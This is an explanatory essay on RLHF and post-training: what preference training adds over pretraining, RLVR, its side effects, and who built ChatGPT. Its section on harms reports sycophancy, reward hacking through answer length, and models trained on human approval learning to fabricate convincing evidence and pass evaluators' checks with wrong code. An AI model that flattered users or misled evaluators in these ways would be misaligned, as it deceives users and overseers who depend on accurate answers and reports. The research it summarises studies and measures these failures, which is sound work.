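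Most of the large differences involved words such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", which set the tone of an answer or begin a refusal. The base and chat models mostly agreed on the words that stated facts. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" as the most likely next word, given the preceding text.

These percentages make the two models look more alike than they would be in use, because the base model predicts each token from the text the chat model has written so far. In a 200-token answer, the base model would have preferred a different token about 45 times, and any of those choices could have led to a different text. A single token can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "cannot" replaces "can".

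Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without training. Their prompt, URIAL, is 1,011 tokens long and contains a general description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and three sample answers. GPT models graded the outputs from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The table gives the averages.

| Base model | Simple template | URIAL prompt | Developer's tuned version |
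|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

The prompt did slightly better than RLHF on the large Llama model and slightly worse on the small one. Nearly all of the gap on the small model was in safety, where the prompt scored 4.29 and RLHF scored 5.00. Without safety, the averages would be 4.34 for the prompt and 4.36 for RLHF.

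The prompt still depends partly on RLHF, though. Lin and colleagues noticed that people like the way ChatGPT structures its answers, suspected that human feedback had led it to use lists so often, and wrote their three samples in a similar style. Once RLHF has produced a style that people like, others can copy it with little effort. Lin and colleagues also write that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need training.

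### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of exams, from university entrance tests to sommelier certificates. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed by up to 13 points in both directions. Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7% and microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, but the microeconomics exam had only 30 questions, so the drop amounts to four answers.

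This is good evidence that RLHF added little exam knowledge. It doesn't show how useful RLHF was to someone asking a question without giving examples, because the test prompts included worked examples from a similar exam. Those examples showed the base model what to do, which is a large part of what RLHF is for. OpenAI didn't make the same comparison on essay questions, where its testing method probably favoured the model that could follow instructions.

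On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF improved it a lot. For example, on a question about whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, GPT-4 picked "yes" over the familiar saying. RLHF seems to have changed how likely GPT-4 was to output different things it had already learned.

Microsoft tested GPT-4 on medical questions in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023). The base model scored 3 to 5% higher than the tuned version OpenAI released.

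### Good style, wrong facts

Much of the evidence above depends on judges who read two answers and pick one. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed how misleading these judgments can be. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models on ChatGPT's outputs, using up to 150 million tokens. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

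The imitation models had copied ChatGPT's style closely. The share of their answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and when ChatGPT used a list, they used one too 81% of the time, up from 13%. But their knowledge hadn't improved. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 17% to 10% and the 13-billion-parameter model from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Training on ChatGPT's answers to this specific kind of question raised the two models' scores to 22% and 27%.

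Gudibande and colleagues didn't test RLHF, though some people cite this finding as a reason to prefer it to imitation. They concluded that the base models used for imitation were too weak, which supports the view that pretraining matters most. Their results also cast doubt on evidence from both sides of the argument, since LIMA and InstructGPT both did well on tests of which answers people preferred.

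### Preference training from the same base model

A fairer test starts with one base model and adds the stages of training one at a time. Meta did this with Llama 2. After supervised fine-tuning, its researchers trained five successive RLHF versions, collecting new human comparisons along the way. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the model overtook ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety after the third version. Meta's own reward models did the scoring, and they may have been biased towards a model trained to score well on them. When GPT-4 did the scoring, the final version still won more than 60% of the time.

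For the first four versions of Llama 2's chat model, Meta used rejection sampling instead of PPO, fine-tuning the model on the highest-scoring answers. Human preferences therefore improved Llama 2 a lot, but by Meta's measure it had passed ChatGPT before Meta used PPO.

The Allen Institute for AI published scores for every stage of its open model Tülu 3, built on Meta's Llama 3.1. After supervised fine-tuning came DPO, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answers. These are the scores that Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, give for the 405-billion-parameter version:

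| Test | SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, preferred answers (%) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| IFEval, precise instructions (%) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| PopQA, recall of facts (%) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| MATH, competition problems (%) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Average of all tests | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

DPO made the model's answers far more likely to win a comparison, even after a correction for length, but didn't help it recall facts. It also made the model slightly worse at mathematics, though RLVR more than made up for that. The average score rose by only 2.1 points with DPO, which doesn't show how uneven the effect was.

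### Unfamiliar requests

Chat models have to handle requests unlike those in their training data. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared three methods that all started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA:

- supervised fine-tuning alone,
- sampling 16 answers from the fine-tuned model and keeping the one that a reward model liked best, and
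- RLHF with PPO.

With GPT-4 as the judge, RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but its lead did not usually grow on the unfamiliar ones. When models trained on Reddit posts had to summarise news articles, the performance of all three methods fell by about the same amount. The same was true with a moderately different set of instructions. RLHF held up much better only on the hardest test, where one request contained several steps that built on each other.

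These mixed results don't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that RLHF generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. But the test where RLHF stood out is close to what people ask of an assistant.

Using RLHF's reward model to choose the best of 16 answers, without any reinforcement learning, beat RLHF at summarising but lost to it at following instructions. At least for summaries, then, the learned preferences seem to have mattered more than PPO. The method is too slow for most products because the model has to write 16 answers for every one the user sees.

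### How far the results conflict

The experiments conflict much less once one separates what they measure.

| What the test measures | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Format and tone | Token comparison, URIAL | A short prompt or a few good examples achieve most of it |
| Preference between answers | LIMA, Llama 2, AlpacaEval | Preference training adds a lot to ordinary fine-tuning |
| Knowledge | GPT-4's exams, PopQA, Natural Questions | Post-training adds little and can do harm |
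| Avoiding popular falsehoods | TruthfulQA | Large gain after RLHF |
| Unfamiliar, complicated instructions | Kirk's hardest test | RLHF is clearly ahead of SFT |
| Solving problems | MATH | Preference training doesn't help; RLVR does |

The superficial alignment hypothesis is roughly right that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, but it overstates how much of the rest is format. Resisting a popular falsehood or completing every step of a long request takes more than the right format, and users notice when a chat model fails at either.

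Studies still disagree about how much RLHF adds. On everyday requests, Lin and colleagues found a prompted 70-billion-parameter base model slightly better than Meta's RLHF version, while Llama 2 and Tülu 3 improved a lot with preference training. This may be partly because the prompt and the training fix the same faults, so either one seems to help a lot when compared with a model that has neither. A useful test would compare the same prompt with SFT and RLHF on long, multi-step tasks, where Kirk's results suggest that RLHF would do best.

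Pretraining gave the chat models of 2022 and 2023 most of their abilities, and supervised fine-tuning or a good prompt made them usable. Human preference data made them noticeably better and more dependable. PPO itself probably contributed the least, since DPO and best-of-several sampling achieved much of the same effect.

### Post-training since DeepSeek-R1

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), they used it mainly for RLHF before OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek-R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, showed that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) could produce long reasoning in which a model checks and corrects itself. In March 2026, *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* described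 RLVR as the dominant way to post-train reasoning models.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Like REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, it compares several answers to the same prompt instead of using a value function. If the $G$ answers earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ of 1 or 0, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

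If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

RLVR needs a program to check answers, which *SARL* (2026) describes as a bottleneck wherever the truth is ambiguous. Preferences are still useful in those cases. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (April 2026) calls RLHF the dominant technique for shaping a model's behaviour after pretraining. This is compatible with the similar claim about RLVR, which concerns reasoning rather than behaviour. Researchers are also trying to combine the rewards used in RLHF and RLVR, as in *G3PO* (2026).

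Models now do much of the judging, as in Anthropic's constitutional AI. In another early case, OpenAI had people write rubrics, and GPT-4 itself used them to sort each answer into a category, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal or disallowed content. The category determined an extra reward during RLHF. Human preferences enter such systems through the written rules as well as through comparisons.

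It is hard to say how much each ingredient contributes to the leading commercial models. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that none of the top 50 models on a popular chatbot leaderboard had released its post-training data.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Researchers now disagree about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in much the same way they disagreed about RLHF. Some think it teaches models to solve new problems, while others think it only makes them more likely to produce solutions that the base model could already find.

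The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Training can make a model much better on the first try while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, an average of 96%, while the trained model never solves B and averages 50%.

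A 2025 study by Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises the study as finding that RLVR often raised pass@1 but did not widen the range of problems a model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it. GRPO helps explain this, because it has no correct answer to reinforce when the model never solves a problem.

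*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends the opposite view. It argues that RLVR can improve the small steps a model already manages, and that the model can then combine them into solutions the base model didn't produce. This is plausible because improvements to each step compound. If a problem takes 20 steps and each succeeds half the time, about one attempt in a million succeeds. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, about one attempt in eight does, so a problem that was out of reach in practice becomes solvable without any new steps. Experiments on artificial puzzles, where researchers can control which skills a problem needs, have found large pass@k gains of this kind.

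The June 2026 work on curricula partly reconciles the two findings. According to this work, standard RLVR tends to stay within the base model's range, but training can extend that range if something else first makes hard problems learnable, such as an ordering that leads up to them. On this view, whether reinforcement learning adds ability depends on which problems the model practises on.

Pass@k may exaggerate what base models can do because it counts a lucky guess as a solution, and 256 attempts give a model many chances to guess an answer that is a short number. A correct answer is also poor evidence that a trained model's reasoning was sound. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much a model's answer changes when its written reasoning is cut short, and found that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to make the answer depend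 on the reasoning.

Pass@1 is usually more relevant to people using a chat model. A base model that finds the right answer once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right.

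## What does RLHF make worse?

RLHF rewards approval, which is only a stand-in for quality. People misjudge some answers, the reward model mispredicts some of their judgements, and reinforcement learning trains the chat model to exploit both kinds of error. Experiments that replace one of these parts with something more reliable help show which part causes which harm.

### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) removed human error from the process by treating InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, and then trained a policy on a proxy's scores. As the policy's training went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

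They measured how far the policy had moved as $d = \sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$, where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning. The gold score, counted from 0 at the start, fitted

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

$\alpha$ sets how much quality the policy gains per unit of distance early on, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that gain shrinks. The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it peaks at 1.36 when $d = 2.7$ and falls back to zero at $d = 7.4$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to $d = 4.5$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ hardly changed.

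Gao and colleagues link the two terms to different errors. If a proxy's score is true quality plus an equal amount of random noise, about half of any gain in score is noise, which slows progress but never reverses it. Quality falls only if the reward model incorrectly scores answers unlike those in its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

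Bigger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. The KL penalty helped no more than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Their formula also predicts that retraining the reward model $k$ times during training adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gold score. In the first example above, four rounds would give a score of 5.1 at the distance where a single round gives zero. They didn't test this prediction, but Anthropic's weekly retraining in 2022 followed the same idea.

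Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites work that found the same rise and fall with direct preference methods. Developers can manage over-optimisation as long as they have an independent measure of quality they can use to decide when to stop.

### Longer answers

Length is a well-documented shortcut to a high reward. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that longer answers accounted for most of the gain in reward in three settings. Rewarding only length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. They traced the bias mainly to reward models, which easily learn a preference for length from the comparisons used to train them. People also contribute to the bias. ChatGPT's trainers, for example, preferred longer answers.

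RLHF still makes recent models' answers much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary RLHF with GRPO doubled the average answer length of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A reward rescaled to discourage padding kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8. Excess length is probably the easiest of the harms to manage, because a program can count tokens.

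### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model agrees with users when it should correct them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found this behaviour in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To find out whether human judgement was a cause, they had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each answer was. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful answers.

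Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used for Claude 2 on prompts in which a user states a misconception. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers made the test deliberately tough by picking each sycophantic answer from 4,096 samples. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

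Reinforcement learning had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning at Anthropic, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of sycophancy in five families of open models, mostly with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Base models already shifted towards an answer that the prompt attributed to a professor, so this kind of deference comes from pretraining. The base models they could test rarely dropped a correct answer after an objection that gave no reason, but every post-trained model did so more than its base. This behaviour appeared as early as supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

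Agreement is often the right response, which makes sycophancy hard to measure. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore also graded whether the user's claim was valid. They subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable:

| Preference data | All claims (points) | Invalid moral or personal claims (points) |
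|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, a public voting site | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The bias depends on who judges, what they judge and what developers ask of them, and developers can change all three. The usual explanation, that people reward flattery, is therefore too simple.

Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't guarantee a fix. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." A small Llama model trained on rubrics for 20 such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when trained on rubrics for the opposite values. The researchers chose values likely to cause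 trouble, so the result shows that the problem can arise but doesn't establish how common it is.

They also tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a short user profile raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The profiles and questions were synthetic, but the range is good evidence that sycophancy is manageable, since the best models almost never agreed inappropriately on the same questions.

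### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

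Invented numbers can show how this happens. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If user ratings are added with a weight of 0.2, the frank answer wins by 1.04 to 0.88. At a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 1.15 to 1.10.

OpenAI's pre-launch tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the users' approval. Because user approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release, the release test was unlikely to catch an error in the training.

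In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In May it also promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over bad behaviour even when user ratings are good. The tests seem more promising, because long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval.

### Convincing wrong answers

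In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied errors that are harder to spot than flattery, which is fairly easy to recognise once someone looks for it. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, which evaluators had ten minutes to test.

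The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. They used reward models based on human judgements for the questions, and rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the evaluators checked code.

| Reward | Rise in approval (points) | All judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
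| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Nobody had trained the models to deceive, but they learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the few tests evaluators wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the version written before RLHF passed 58.3%.

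When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled evaluators far less often and got more answers right. The problem therefore came from rewards that reproduced people's shortcuts, not from reinforcement learning itself. A reward model that predicted people's judgments more accurately wouldn't fix this, because it would reproduce their shortcuts more closely.

The models were small and the time limits strict, so the effect may differ in size in a well-run commercial process. Developers can also avoid much of the problem in mathematics and code by using programs to check answers, or they can give judges more time and better tools. The problem is hardest to manage when checking is slow or expensive. One proposed safeguard, a detector that reads a network's internal activity, had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but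 it did little better than chance on these models.

### Calibration

A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time on answers to which it assigns a 70% probability. OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Post-training "hurts calibration significantly", though RLHF hardly changed the model's average exam score.

The training objective can cause this without any human error. Suppose a question has two options, the available evidence makes the first one right 70% of the time, and the model gives it a probability $q$. The average next-token loss and the average reward, at 1 point per correct answer, are

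$$\text{loss} = -0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q), \qquad \text{reward} = 0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$, the true probability, but the reward is highest at $q = 1$, because always choosing the likelier option earns the most points. A KL penalty weakens the incentive towards certainty but doesn't remove it.

Later measurements differ on how much post-training harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that a Mistral model trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, more so than its base and SFT versions. But *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models were better calibrated than their base models at every size tested, so the harm isn't inevitable.

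Developers can also correct the probabilities afterwards. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that uses a small base model as a guide. The method cut GPT-4o's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 21.2% to 7.0%. This helps software that reads the probabilities, but it doesn't make the wording of answers less confident.

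### Variety

Maximising a reward also narrows the range of answers. The best policy multiplies an answer's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is now the weight of the KL penalty. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, an answer whose reward is 0.05 higher than a rival's becomes about 12 times more probable relative to that rival, even though a difference of 0.05 on the Bradley–Terry scale means people would prefer it only 51% of the time. Training usually stops before the model reaches the best policy, but it moves the model towards it.

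The measurements agree with the formula. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the randomness of a model's answers fell continuously during RLHF. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) summarises studies that found answers varied less in wording, grammar and meaning after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning.

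Variety also falls when a program checks the answers, so human judges and reward models can't be the only cause. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that variety fell even on problems the model hadn't solved, as what it learned from solved problems carried over to the others. This matters more to someone who wants ten ideas for a story than to someone who wants one correct answer.

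Developers can reward variety directly. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a bonus that encourages different choices of token in the same situation. The resulting models' answers varied more in wording and meaning than those from ordinary RLHF, and were of about the same quality.

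## Who gets the credit for turning RLHF into ChatGPT?

ChatGPT spread faster than anyone at OpenAI had expected, despite RLHF's faults. Journalists have credited it to various individuals, although dozens of people worked on it. Researchers disagree about how much of its success came from RLHF. Some wish the method had arrived later because they think ChatGPT sped up a dangerous race.

### Who led the work?

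Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 Atari paper, describes the early years in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He writes that he considered starting with feedback generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him to go straight to feedback from people. In mid-2017 Alec Radford helped him try the method on an LSTM language model, but the results were too weak to justify scaling up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time and was more convinced that language was the right place to test RLHF.

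| Work | Who led it | Moves between laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games, 2017 | Christiano at OpenAI, working with Jan Leike and others at DeepMind | Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021 |
| First RLHF on language models at OpenAI, 2018–19 | Irving | Irving left for DeepMind and co-wrote the Sparrow paper |
| Summaries, 2020 | Christiano | Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021 to work on theory |
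| InstructGPT, 2022 | Ryan Lowe and Leike | Leike had come from DeepMind, and left for Anthropic in 2024 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | John Schulman | Schulman left for Anthropic in 2024 and moved on in 2025 |

Christiano is describing his own work, but the InstructGPT paper supports his account of how it ended. Ouyang and colleagues call InstructGPT a joint project of OpenAI's alignment team, name Lowe and Leike as team leads, and mark nine of the twenty authors as primary. Amanda Askell, another author, had moved to Anthropic by the time the paper came out.

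OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all presented RLHF assistants in 2022. Some of the people behind them had worked on the method together, so the assistants weren't independent inventions, and it makes more sense to credit that group than any one company.

ChatGPT has no paper and no named authors. In its announcement, OpenAI thanks more than 80 people without giving their roles. Schulman comes first, and the next eleven names are in alphabetical order by first name, which suggests a leader and a core team. The list also includes nine of InstructGPT's authors and Łukasz Kaiser, one of the eight people who wrote the Transformer paper.

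The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024), says that Schulman "led the creation of ChatGPT". Kara Manke of UC Berkeley writes that he led the reinforcement learning team that developed it, a narrower claim that leaves more room for other contributors. Both descriptions fit the order of OpenAI's list. The headline of Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023) is harder to defend, because it says Sam Altman "built" the technology. As chief executive, Altman had a large role in the funding and the decision to release a chatbot, but he isn't among the people OpenAI thanks for making ChatGPT.

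Accounts that focus on researchers also leave out the engineers who turned a model into a service. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work*, Evan Morikawa describes managing these engineers through ChatGPT's launch and rapid growth. They worked in OpenAI's Applied group, whose job was to bring the company's research to the public.

### The labellers

The people whose choices trained the reward models get even less credit. Ouyang and colleagues hired InstructGPT's contractors through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers generally wanted at least 75% agreement with their own flags and an average mark of 6 out of 7 for the replies. They also wanted a team that could recognise offensive speech about many groups. Because they couldn't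 legally hire by demographic group, they asked applicants which topics and cultures they felt able to judge.

In an anonymous survey, 17 of the 19 contractors who answered agreed that the pay was fair, and none disagreed. About half of the contractors didn't answer, though, and unhappy contractors may have been less likely to stay or reply.

Ouyang and colleagues thank 39 labellers by name. At least three of them, Emill Jayson Caypuno, Rachelle Froyalde and Jennifer Brillo, had also worked on OpenAI's 2020 summarization project. Stiennon and colleagues call the contractors' data for that project "essential". OpenAI's ChatGPT announcement describes what the trainers did but doesn't name them.

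Labellers sometimes shaped ChatGPT in ways that nobody had planned. Heaven (2023) interviewed Schulman, Leike, Liam Fedus and Sandhini Agarwal, who all worked on ChatGPT, for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* in MIT Technology Review. Leike told him that the line "As a language model trained by OpenAI" emerged during training. OpenAI hadn't explicitly put it there, but labellers gave high rankings to answers that contained it.

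OpenAI's researchers also helped set the standard by writing the labellers' instructions and settling unclear cases in a shared chat room. The customers' prompts mattered too, and for most of the project OpenAI picked its customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues therefore say they aligned the model to their own preferences as well as the labellers'.

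People often confuse these contractors with a group of workers in Kenya. In January 2023, TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* revealed that OpenAI had outsourced the labelling of toxic text. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama, an outsourcing firm in Kenya, tens of thousands of passages, some with graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* (2023). Sama paid its labellers between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023) reports that OpenAI confirmed the labellers had helped to build a tool that tags problematic content.

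InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers, whereas Sama's workers in Kenya labelled passages as violent, hateful or sexually abusive to train a detector for such text. A detector can filter a chatbot's output without changing how the chatbot writes, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a filter of this general kind. The Kenyan workers therefore helped make a public chatbot acceptable, but nothing in this reporting suggests that they ranked answers for RLHF. The survey about fair pay doesn't cover them.

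### Why did ChatGPT succeed?

The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch, according to a Reuters report quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. OpenAI's staff considered the underlying technology two years old already. Leike said "We don't know" when Heaven asked what had made ChatGPT spread so fast.

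Leike pointed out that the same basic models had been available through OpenAI's API, its paid service for developers, for almost a year. Schulman said ChatGPT's standard benchmark scores weren't substantially different from those of earlier models. He thought the chatbot was more accessible, better at working out what people meant, and easier to correct over several turns. Fedus said the added conversational data had made a big difference.

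GPT-3.5 didn't attract a mass audience during its year on the API, which is strong evidence that a better base model wasn't enough. But that doesn't show whether RLHF or the free chat page made the difference. OpenAI used PPO to train text-davinci-003, the successor to text-davinci-002, and released it only a few days before ChatGPT, so the public never had time to react to RLHF without the chat page.

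Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the case for RLHF in his replies to Christiano, calling it approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. That is too strong, because ChatGPT also had a better base model, new dialogue data and a new interface. Habryka also thought RLHF gave OpenAI finer control than imitation could, especially over controversial remarks, which had been the biggest problem for earlier chatbots.

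Christiano thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect to RLHF. In his view, ChatGPT did well because OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary users and made it easy to reach, at a time when most people hadn't noticed how far language models had come. He thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their models were much weaker. Another commenter gave nearly all the credit to the free and convenient interface, and guessed that a chatbot made with imitation and clever prompts would have excited journalists and investors just as much.

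One user's experience counts against that last view. They had tried several times to hold interesting conversations with text-davinci-002 and been unimpressed, but on ChatGPT's first day they felt it was much better at dialogue. This is only one person's impression, and it doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the dialogue data.

Habryka later proposed Bing Chat as a test case. Microsoft released it in February 2023, and the chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney showed the difference between a viable product and one that wasn't. But the argument depends on that guess, and Sydney also faced attacks that ChatGPT didn't, because it could search the web and some users planted pages for it to find.

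Habryka is probably right that average benchmark scores miss some of RLHF's value, because a free chatbot has to cope with millions of people, including many who want to embarrass its maker. Agarwal told Heaven that training on human preferences had taught ChatGPT to refuse many requests. But a small amount of well-chosen data can also have a large effect. Schulman told Patel that early versions claimed to have sent emails, and that roughly 30 examples of the model explaining what it couldn't do largely fixed this, even for abilities the examples didn't mention.

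ChatGPT probably needed a strong base model, training for conversation and an easy way for anyone to try it. The free chat page best explains why it succeeded in November 2022 and not earlier that year. RLHF made the model more pleasant and less likely to cause a scandal, but nobody has shown that a version trained only on good conversations would have failed.

### Did the work make AI safer?

Christiano never saw RLHF as a complete solution. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly. This fails when people can't judge the consequences, or when a system behaves well until it can do irreversible harm. But before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought learning from such expensive judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong later.

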